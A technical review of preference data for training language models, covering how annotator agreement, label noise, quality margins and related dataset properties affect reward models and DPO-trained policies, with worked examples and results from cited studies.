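# Dataset properties that predict reward-model and policy quality

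## What preference data is used for and how its quality is judged

Preference data records comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Developers use it late in training, once a language model can already write fluent text and follow instructions, to move its answers toward the kind that people like better. The data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks the better answer as chosen and the other as rejected. Public datasets hold from about ten thousand to several hundred thousand pairs. The labels come from paid annotators, users, a program that can check the answers, or a judge, which is a language model that scores or compares answers.

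Comparisons are popular because people find it easier to compare answers than to write or score them. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert points out that telling a good answer from a bad one takes far less skill than writing a good one. Zhao (2026) adds in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater who could not say whether an answer deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1 can often confidently pick the safer or more accurate of two answers.

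Data and training runs cost money, so developers want to know in advance which datasets will produce a good model. Researchers have proposed several properties that might predict this, based on how training uses each pair of answers: how far annotators agree, whether the labels are correct, how large the gap is between the two answers, how good the chosen answer is, whether the model being trained wrote the answers, how hard the pairs are for that model, and how well the dataset covers what the model will encounter in use.

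### From a pair to a reward model

Lambert gives an example of a preference pair that needs no human annotator. The prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Lambert runs the same model twice, once with the rule about the letter and once without it. The first poem opens with "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule throughout. The second opens with "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and breaks the rule with its first word. Lambert then pairs both poems with the full prompt and labels the first as chosen and the second as rejected. The labels mean only that the first poem is better than the second, not that it is good. Lambert notes that a model can still learn from a pair in which both answers are right or both are wrong.

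One way to use the pair is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Developers usually make it from a copy of a language model by adding a small output layer. To connect scores with labels they need an assumption about how the two relate, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that one answer wins depend only on the difference between the two scores:

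$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the chosen answer, $y^-$ the rejected answer and $r$ the score. The function $\sigma$ turns any difference $d$ into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Beyond that the curve flattens, so going from 3 to 5 adds only about four percentage points.

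Training then adjusts the reward model so that the labels in the dataset become as probable as possible. The quantity it minimizes, the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all pairs in the dataset. If the chosen poem leads by 3 points, the pair adds about 0.05 to the loss. If it trails by 3, the pair adds about 3.05. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore drive most of the learning, and pairs that it ranks comfortably contribute almost nothing. There is an awkward side to this. A pair with a wrong label looks exactly like a pair that the model has ranked wrongly, and the more firmly the model holds the correct ranking, the harder that pair pushes against it.

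The loss also does not determine the absolute level of the scores. Zhao shows that adding the same amount to the scores of both answers to a prompt does not change any probability, so we can't tell which answer is better from a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another.

### From the reward model to the policy

The reward model is a means to an end. What users will meet is the policy, the language model that developers are tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes fresh answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The aim in full is to maximize

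$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ has weights $\theta$, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy producing the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

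On this route, the two goldfish poems train only the reward model. The reward model then scores new answers that the policy writes, and the policy learns from those scores.

Rafailov and colleagues found a shorter route, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs and skips the separate reward model. They start from a known result. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the expression above is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the policy:

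$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ would be hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers to one prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

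Each fraction divides an answer's current probability by its probability before training. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen poem a log-probability of −60 and the rejected poem −58. At the first step the policy is identical to the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69, as it is for every pair in the dataset. Some steps later the policy gives the chosen poem −59, a gain of 1, and the rejected poem −62, a drop of 4. The difference between these changes is 5, which becomes 0.5 when multiplied by a $\beta$ of 0.1. The modelled preference for the chosen poem therefore rises from 50% to 62%, and the loss falls to 0.47.

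In this example, the rejected poem started out more probable than the chosen one. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) notes that this also happens in real datasets. It does not affect the formula, which measures only change since the start. Each update raises the probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text. Both poems now affect the policy directly, so the policy may pick up a weakness in the chosen poem. The same pairs can be used for both routes, but their flaws may do different damage in each.

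### Instruction data

Before preference training, developers normally put a model through supervised fine-tuning on instruction data, where each prompt has one answer and the model learns to reproduce it. The loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which involves no rejected answer or reference model. For the goldfish prompt, the dataset would contain the poem that follows the rule, and training would raise the probability of every word in it, including the words in its dull lines.

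Instruction data has one answer per prompt, so there is no margin to measure and no ranking for annotators to disagree about. Correctness, answer quality, difficulty and coverage matter more than they do for preference data, because the single answer is the training target, not just the better of two. Lambert argues that who wrote the answers is usually hardly a question, since developers apply instruction data to a base model, which has only learned to continue text. The resulting model usually becomes both the starting policy and the reference model for the next stage.

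### Two measures of success

A dataset can be good for two things, which researchers measure separately. The simpler measure is reward-model accuracy, which is the share of pairs not used in training where the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

A reward model's measured accuracy depends heavily on where the test pairs come from. Researchers can test on a held-out part of the training dataset, but Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) point out in *RewardBench* that accuracy on older test sets of this kind tops out at 60 to 70%, because the annotators disagreed with one another. Their benchmark measures accuracy on 2,985 pairs with human-verified labels in four areas: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on growing portions of four public datasets and found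 that accuracy on pairs from the same dataset rose with more training data, while scores on RewardBench often stayed flat and sometimes fell.

*RightDiff* (November 2026) still uses RewardBench as a main test. There is also a harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), in which the reward model mostly has to pick the one right answer among four, which lowers the score from guessing to 25%.

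The other measure is the quality of the policy, and it has two parts. One is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge or a person prefers the policy's answer to that of a fixed comparison model. Two automatic benchmarks supply most of the win rates in this literature:

- AlpacaEval 2 measures how often GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, prefers the policy's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's own on 805 everyday instructions.
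- Arena-Hard measures the same kind of preference on 500 difficult prompts, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, filtered from 200,000 real user queries.

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores both reflect the biases of the judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, compared the baseline model with itself under different instructions about length. Its win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. They then fitted a regression to estimate the win rate at equal length, which narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Papers report win rates both with and without this correction, and these are different quantities. Arena-Hard shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders to cancel any preference for the first answer. Version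 2 of Arena-Hard has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a summary of the project's code.

Policy quality also includes capability, which researchers measure with benchmarks whose answers a program can mark as right or wrong, such as GSM8K for school mathematics, MMLU for multiple-choice knowledge, and IFEval for instruction following. A policy's win rate can rise while its scores on these benchmarks fall. Malik and colleagues also found that the reward model with the highest score on a reward-model benchmark does not necessarily produce the best policy.

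### One pair, seven readings

An invented preference pair helps show how the proposed properties relate. A user asks whether they will make a 12:30 meeting, ten minutes' walk from the station, if their train leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours and 35 minutes. Answer A says that the train arrives at 12:15, which leaves five minutes to spare. Answer B is friendlier but wrongly puts the arrival at 12:05, which would leave fifteen. The policy wrote A, and another model wrote B. Four of five annotators prefer A, and a judge gives A 8 out of 10 and B 5.

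| Property | Reading for this pair | What the reading depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 4 votes to 1 | the pair and its annotators |
| Label correctness | correct, since the train arrives at 12:15 | the pair and the facts |
| Margin | 8 − 5 = 3 points | the pair and whatever does the scoring |
| Quality of the chosen answer | 8 out of 10 | the chosen answer and whatever does the scoring |
| On-policyness | one answer of two | the pair and a particular policy |
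| Difficulty | none until someone names a model | the pair and a particular model |
| Coverage | none from a single pair | the whole dataset and its intended use |

Annotator votes and judge scores may seem to measure the same thing, but they do not convert into one another. If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, a vote of 4 to 1 would correspond to a score difference of about 1.4. The same formula would convert the judge's difference of 3 into a predicted preference of 95%, whereas the annotators showed a preference of 80%. Neither figure is a mistake, because the judge's ten-point scale has no fixed relation to Bradley-Terry scores. A developer who keeps only unanimous pairs would discard this pair, while one who keeps only pairs with a judge margin of 3 or more would train on it.

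Agreement also depends on how and when it is measured. Four of the five annotators on the train question chose A, which is 80%, but only six of the ten possible pairs of annotators voted alike. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a dataset that keeps the three most similar votes for each pair of responses, averages them, and drops pairs whose votes remain far apart. On the train question, if the votes were about equally strong, this rule would keep three votes for A and discard the dissenting vote. Across the whole dataset, it raised Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, from 0.489 to 0.843. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a successor that collects three to five votes per pair and also leaves the most disputed pairs out of reward-model training. Ordinary training discards the vote count and the judge's points, because the losses above use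 only the fact that A is better than B.

High agreement among annotators doesn't prove that a label is correct. If four of the five annotators had chosen B for its tone, agreement would have been just as high, but the label would have been wrong. Arithmetic can settle which answer is correct in this example, but most prompts have no such check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats preference labels as judgments, not ground truth, and warns that annotators may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

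Margin is the most ambiguous of the seven, because "gap" can mean several things. A and B are far apart in the judge's points but close in wording, since they share most of their sentences and differ in two numbers and a tone. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compared such measures on real data and found that the margin in a judge's ratings correlated positively with the margin in a reward model's scores, but negatively with the distance between embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the two texts. Two papers that recommend "large gaps" may therefore mean different pairs. Margin is also separate from quality, since a pair with scores of 5 and 2 has the same margin as A and B but a much worse chosen answer.

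On-policyness and difficulty depend on the model as well as the pair, so they can change while the text stays the same. If another team uses the pair to train an unrelated model, neither answer is on-policy for that model. (If their model is a close relative of the one that wrote A, many would still count A as on-policy, since the field uses the term loosely to cover the current family of models.) *RightDiff* measures difficulty by having a reward model judge each pair eight times, and keeps for the last stage of training the pairs that the model gets right two to six times. A small model might get the train question right that often and a large one all eight times, so the pair would be kept for the small model and dropped for the large one. The margin inside DPO's loss also depends on the models used, in this case the policy and the reference model, and it changes with every update.

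Unlike the other properties, coverage cannot be judged by inspecting single pairs. Ten thousand timetable questions with unanimous votes, correct labels and excellent chosen answers would still be a poor dataset for an assistant that people consult about their health. Kappa and the rate of label noise (the share of labels that point to the worse answer) also describe a whole dataset, but they only summarize what one could check pair by pair.

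A dataset's publisher can report agreement, the judge's margins and the quality of the chosen answers once, for all users. It cannot report on-policyness or difficulty for a model that does not exist yet. If agreement, margins or answer quality predict training results, developers can compare datasets using the published figures, but if on-policyness or difficulty predicts them, each developer has to measure the datasets again for each model.

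In 2024 Shen and colleagues wrote that little was known about when one preference dataset is better than another, or what "better" would mean. Many more measurements exist now, but none has proved best. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback. It compared the models' accuracy with their learned margins and with connectivity, a coverage-like measure of how well the training comparisons link up with the test data. UltraFeedback produced the most accurate model and much larger margins, though another dataset had the best connectivity. That model also had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of data, and four datasets are too few to separate these causes. Researchers still disagree about which of these properties,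 measured before training, predicts how the reward model or the policy will turn out.

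## The view that labels must be correct and annotators must agree

The case for clean labels starts with the fact that a wrong label trains the model to prefer the worse response, and both training losses give mislabeled pairs extra weight. In RLHF, policy training can then amplify the reward model's errors because the policy learns to exploit them, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026).

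Bad labels can also go unnoticed for a long time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a judge. The corrected ratings favoured a different answer in nearly half of all examples, and the bug was found only through manual inspection, months after release.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* uses test scores to argue for this view. Llama-3-70B reward models trained on three older human-labelled datasets, including HH-RLHF (Anthropic's comparisons of dialogue answers for helpfulness and harmlessness), scored at most 60% on RewardBench's hard chat pairs. The same model trained on HelpSteer2, which has several annotators per pair, scored above 80%. The datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so label noise is a plausible but unproven cause of the gap.

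### How much annotators agree

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same label. Two people tossing coins would reach 50%, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators agree on 75% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

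Chance agreement rises when one label is much more common than the other. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether legal answers were faithful to their sources, yet kappa was lower for this criterion than for the others. If each judge called 90% of answers faithful, for example, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and 84.3% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.13. This is mostly not a problem for preference labels, because the order of the two answers is usually arbitrary and each position wins about half the time.

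Researchers measure agreement on graded labels ("slightly better", "much better") with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computed it from the individual labels behind two datasets, including the disputed pairs that the published version of HelpSteer2 leaves out.

| Dataset | Agreement | What the figure compares |
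|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 63% raw | researchers and annotators |
| HH-RLHF | 56.1% raw | Wu's 50 online participants and the published labels |
| MultiPref | weighted kappa 0.268 | four annotators per pair |
| HelpSteer2 | weighted kappa 0.389 | three to five annotators per pair, from their helpfulness scores |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | weighted kappa 0.489 | three to five annotators per pair, choosing directly |

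These figures are low for data that training treats as correct. In addition to the filtering described earlier, HelpSteer2-Preference drops the 22% of samples whose averaged preference rounds to zero, which raises the last figure to 0.878. Much of that rise is automatic, because these steps remove the votes and pairs that lowered kappa.

We can calculate an error rate from agreement under the strong assumption that every annotator is wrong with the same probability $e$, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, so 63% agreement means that about 24% of labels are wrong. A majority of three such annotators would be wrong about 15% of the time, and a majority of five about 10%. This argument for paying for several labels per pair depends entirely on the errors being independent.

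### What random flips do to the signal

Suppose that a share $p$ of careful annotators would prefer answer A to answer B, and that each recorded label then flips with probability $e$. A label for A is either a true vote for A that survived or a vote for B that flipped:

$$p_{\text{observed}} = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With $p = 0.8$ and 30% flips, the observed share is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. A still ranks first, as it would at any flip rate below 50%, but its lead over an even split shrinks from 30 points to 12, and the matching Bradley-Terry score difference falls from 1.39 to 0.49.

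A smaller lead takes more votes to detect because sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of votes. A lead 0.4 times as large needs about 1 / 0.4² = 6.25 times as many votes.

| Flip rate | Observed preference (true value 80%) | Comparisons needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 68% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 62% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 56% | 25 |
| 45% | 53% | 100 |
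| 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *ROPO* that the same formula applies to DPO. The policy that minimizes DPO's loss on flipped labels learns the observed preference of 62%, not the true 80%. They also showed why a half-trained model detects bad labels poorly. With 30% of labels flipped and true preferences of 60%, wrong labels are sure to have a higher loss than right ones only once the model is within 4 percentage points of its final preferences.

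### How much noise a policy tolerates

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of label noise on policies. They fine-tuned T5-Large (770 million parameters) to summarize Reddit posts and to continue dialogues, then sampled eight answers per prompt and grouped them into four pairs. They used a larger reward model to label the pairs and treated its labels as correct. They then corrupted these labels at rates from 5% to 50%, trained the policy on them with DPO, and used the same reward model to compare the trained policy with the starting one.

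Adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The trained policy still won more than half of its comparisons at 45% noise, but at 50% training made the policy worse. The table above shows a similar pattern, with a slow decline followed by a steep one.

T5-Large was small even in 2024, but Liang and colleagues ran a similar test on two models with 7 billion parameters. They flipped labels at random in three datasets and used GPT-4 as the judge. These are the win rates after ordinary DPO:

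| Dataset | Base model | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| UltraFeedback | Llama-2-7B | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% |
| Alpaca Comparison | Mistral-7B | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Alpaca Comparison | Llama-2-7B | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% |
| TL;DR summaries | Mistral-7B | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| TL;DR summaries | Llama-2-7B | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |

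Flipping 40% of the labels lowered scores by 4 to 8 points on the first two datasets and by 13 and 22 points on summaries. Liang and colleagues suggest that summarizing is a more objective task and so more sensitive to noise. The tasks also used different comparison answers. Dialogue policies were compared with an older OpenAI model, and summarization policies with the dataset's own chosen summaries. The flips were added to whatever errors the datasets already had. If 20% of labels were wrong to begin with, flipping 40% at random makes 44% wrong.

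Changing DPO's $\beta$, which controls how far the policy may move from the reference model, does not undo the harm from wrong labels. Gao and colleagues raised $\beta$ without benefit. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, lowered it and still could not match training on clean labels. Filtering worked better for Gao and colleagues, but only for some kinds of noise. They kept the pairs whose scores were far apart, which helped when errors were concentrated on pairs with close scores, even though the filter discarded more than half of the data. When flipped labels were spread evenly, filtering did not help because it removed correct and wrong labels in equal proportion.

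Reward models show a similar tolerance, at least on the usual measure, accuracy. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% with clean labels to 75.7% when half of the training labels were arbitrary. About half of arbitrary labels are right by chance, so this is roughly equivalent to flipping 25% of the labels. Accuracy fell little on safety pairs and more on reasoning and hard chat pairs.

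Accuracy can understate the damage from wrong labels. Wu swapped labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters. At 10% swaps, accuracy dropped by only 0.9 points. The average score margin between chosen and rejected answers halved at 16% swaps for the small model and 33% for the large one. Swaps shrink the margin before they reverse the ranking, and accuracy measures only the ranking. Wu then used the small models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt. As the share of swapped labels rose, the picks improved less on a random choice, and at 50% they didn't improve on it at all. Yet the scores these models gave their picks still rose with the number of answers, even for the model trained on pure noise.

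More data can make up for random noise in labels. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained much smaller reward models on those labels. They measured how much true reward the small models could gain by choosing among up to 8,192 answers. With exact labels, the largest gain grew linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of labeled pairs. They repeated the test with labels drawn at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the exact ones. The gain still grew linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, though the R² for the smallest model fell from 0.992 to 0.951. They suspect that noisy labels require more pairs before the pattern becomes clear.

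A curve can keep its shape and still fit well after dropping in height, so the result does not mean that a third of the labels can be wrong without doing harm. But the curve is so flat that losing data has little effect. If 30% flips made 300,000 comparisons only as informative as about 50,000 without flips, as the arithmetic above suggests, $\sqrt{\log M}$ would fall by only 7%. The noise in this study was also fairly harmless, because Bradley-Terry sampling puts most wrong labels on pairs whose answers are nearly equal in quality.

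Not all training tolerates label noise. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise when a policy learns from rewards for matching a reference answer, as in mathematics. Accuracy fell measurably when 20 to 30% of the reference answers were wrong, and none of the improved algorithms the paper tested made up for the loss at 50%.

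### Why systematic errors do not average out

All of this assumes that labeling errors are random, but real annotators have systematic biases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists several, including a preference for longer answers because they look more helpful. Suppose that the shorter answer is better in every pair of some group, but 60% of annotators choose the longer one. A reward model trained on ten of these labels might still learn the right preference by chance, but one trained on ten thousand will almost certainly learn that longer is better. Adding annotators to each pair doesn't help either, because the majority vote will then favor the longer answer nearly every time.

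A bias averages out only if it is unrelated to the answers. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. If they favour whichever answer they read last, shuffling the order turns the bias into random noise. Shuffling can't remove a bias toward longer answers, because length is a property of the answer itself. If a reward model has learned to reward length, a policy can easily raise its score by writing longer answers.

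Errors also cluster on particular pairs. *CleanRM* (2026) gives the example of emotional support, where annotators who value validation may choose an answer that is worse overall. It uses a few clean labels to correct for error rates that vary from pair to pair. Wu tested the effect of clustering by swapping 30% of labels in two ways. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest margins flipped 23% of the small reward model's preferences, while swapping them on the pairs with the smallest margins flipped 40%, nearly as many as swapping 50% of labels at random.

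This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that noise concentrated on close pairs did no more harm than evenly spread noise at the same rate. But in Gao's simulations even the closest pair was more likely than not to get the right label, so the correct order could still emerge from many similar pairs. Wu reversed every close pair, which left no correct majority to recover. A developer who knows only that 30% of the labels are wrong can't tell which situation applies.

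### Correcting the labels of real datasets

Researchers can test the effect of real label errors by correcting them. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million public preference pairs and checked them in two stages. In the first, people verified a small set under strict rules, using search engines to check facts and running code where needed. A group of language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt. In the second stage, reward models trained on these labels sorted the millions of remaining pairs.

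On an early version with 16 million pairs, they compared the original labels with two curated versions. "Filtered" keeps the pairs whose labels passed the checks, and "corrected" adds the pairs that failed them, with chosen and rejected answers swapped. The scores are averages over reward-model benchmarks:

| Labels | Starting data | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered | 71.0 | 79.0 |
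| Filtered and corrected | 73.0 | 83.0 |
| Filtered without human labels | 71.0 | 74.2 |

Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not raise the reward model's score above its starting point. Training on the corrected labels gave a score 10.8 points higher than training on the original ones, even though both versions contain largely the same pairs, apart from those on which the checks conflicted. In a separate check on sampled pairs, people agreed with the swapped label 92% of the time.

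The results suggest that checking labels for correctness helps more than adding another human opinion. In a test of a single round, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4, and annotators who also had guidelines and tools for checking added 3.2.

Randomly flipping 20 or 30% of labels does modest damage in the experiments above, whereas Liu and colleagues gained almost 11 points by repairing labels. This is probably because errors in public datasets are not random, so training on more of that data repeats the same mistakes. A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the new reward model also improved, averaging 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 31.6 and 34.4 with the team's earlier reward models. However, the new reward model had also been trained on far more data.

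### Disagreement as information

The strongest objection to filtering by agreement is that many disputed pairs contain no error. For example, when a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, annotators split between a 356-word answer that lists factors to consider and a 53-word answer that says it depends on the person, and neither preference is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues found that annotators' preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They sorted samples of these disputed pairs by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and ambiguous prompts contributed in about a fifth of each. Errors in the answers contributed in only 14% and 24%, respectively.

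Majority voting hides these splits. Zhang and colleagues tried to detect disputed pairs from small score differences in ordinary reward models and did slightly worse than chance. They then trained a reward model on every annotator's label to predict both an average score and a spread for each answer. On MultiPref, this model scored 0.615 at detecting disputed pairs, up from 0.458, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping the disagreement in the training data hardly changed accuracy on the preferences themselves (66.4% against 66.3%).

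A simpler method replaces the single label with the share of votes, as in some of the reward models that *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares. The Bradley-Terry loss is then smallest when the score difference matches the vote share, whereas with a single hard label the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. Such methods need the individual votes, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges publishers to release them. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that whoever merges the votes decides which legitimate readings of a prompt the model will learn.

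Defenders of clean labels can accept much of this. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes only labels that contradict themselves, such as a chosen answer rated below the rejected one, and models the remaining disagreement. Errors that produce no such contradiction are hard to tell from differences in taste. For example, a general bias towards long answers and one user's real preference for detail both appear in the data as a choice of the longer answer.

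*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels record stable preferences, others record weak ones that depend on how the question is put, and others record no preference at all. Wu's experiment supports this. Fifty participants chose between pairs of answers and then explained their choices, but on 200 occasions the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. Participants did not object 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. Poor memory may explain part of this, since the page no longer showed both answers, and some explanations still matched the original choice.

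### What agreement can predict

Agreement between annotators predicts how well any reward model can score against their labels. If each label is independently wrong 24% of the time, a perfect reward model will match only 76% of single labels. Agreement also helps developers estimate how many comparisons they must buy. They can't use it to detect errors that annotators share, or to tell a careless annotator from one with unusual taste.

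Annotator agreement also doesn't rank datasets reliably. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on each of dozens of public datasets. The model trained on HelpSteer2, whose published helpfulness ratings reach a weighted kappa of 0.791, averaged 63.6 across seven benchmarks. The model trained on a version of UltraFeedback with no human labels averaged 68.8. HelpSteer2 is much smaller, and its clean labels evidently did not make up for that, although it had beaten HH-RLHF on hard chat pairs. Kappa is most useful for comparing versions of one dataset with the same prompts and answers.

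Dropping pairs that annotators disagree on also widens the average quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, because annotators disagree most often over answers of similar quality. Part of the apparent benefit of agreement may come from that wider gap. However, annotators sometimes agree even when the gap is small. In HelpSteer2-Preference, they consistently favoured one answer in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness scores were equal.

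## The view that the two answers must differ clearly in quality

Some researchers think that a clear gap in quality makes a pair useful, and that developers should select for wide gaps directly instead of filtering by agreement. They argue that a label is more likely to be right when one answer is clearly better, and that a large difference is easier to learn than a small one.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, checked the claim about labels on 512 pairs from HH-RLHF. They sorted the pairs by the difference between a reward model's two scores and had GPT-4 compare each pair 12 times. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest differences, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times for fewer than 40% of pairs. In the fifth with the largest differences, it was that consistent for more than half, and its verdicts matched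 the dataset's labels 83% of the time.

Label errors shrink the score differences that a reward model learns. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) call this parameter shrinkage in *Less is More* and show that selecting pairs with wide measured margins has the opposite effect. Fewer of these pairs are mislabelled, and their measured margins are often wide partly because measurement error happened to favour the chosen answer, so the model learns exaggerated differences. The exaggeration is meant to offset the shrinkage, but it can go too far. If the model can rank every selected pair correctly, larger weights always lower the loss, so training needs regularization or early stopping.

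### Explicit and implicit margins

The explicit margin comes from outside the policy. A reward model or a judge scores both answers, and the margin is the difference:

$$m_{\text{explicit}} = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

The implicit margin comes from the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give the two texts. It is the quantity inside DPO's loss:

$$m_{\text{implicit}} = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

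If a reward model gives the chosen goldfish poem 4 points and the rejected one 1 point, the explicit margin is 3 and stays 3 however the policy changes. The implicit margin starts at 0 and reaches 0.5 after the training steps described earlier.

The explicit margin therefore estimates how much the answers differ in quality, while the implicit margin measures how far one particular model has learned to separate them. Deng and colleagues plotted both for the pairs in UltraFeedback and found only a weak correlation. Pairs with large positive implicit margins had explicit margins anywhere from strongly negative to strongly positive. A negative margin means the scores contradict the label. But implicit margins from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters correlated strongly with each other.

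### Using both margins to check the label

Deng and colleagues concluded that a developer should trust a pair only if both margins support its label. Their selection method, BeeS, has three steps:

1. Train a small model with DPO on a random sample of the dataset. They used Llama-3.2-3B and 2,000 pairs.
2. Compute two margins for every pair in the dataset, an explicit one from a strong reward model and an implicit one from the small model before and after its training.
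3. Turn each margin into a probability that the label is right, by cutting off extreme values and rescaling the rest to run from 0 to 1. Then combine the probabilities and keep the pairs with the highest result.

For two probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the combination rule is

$$P = \frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

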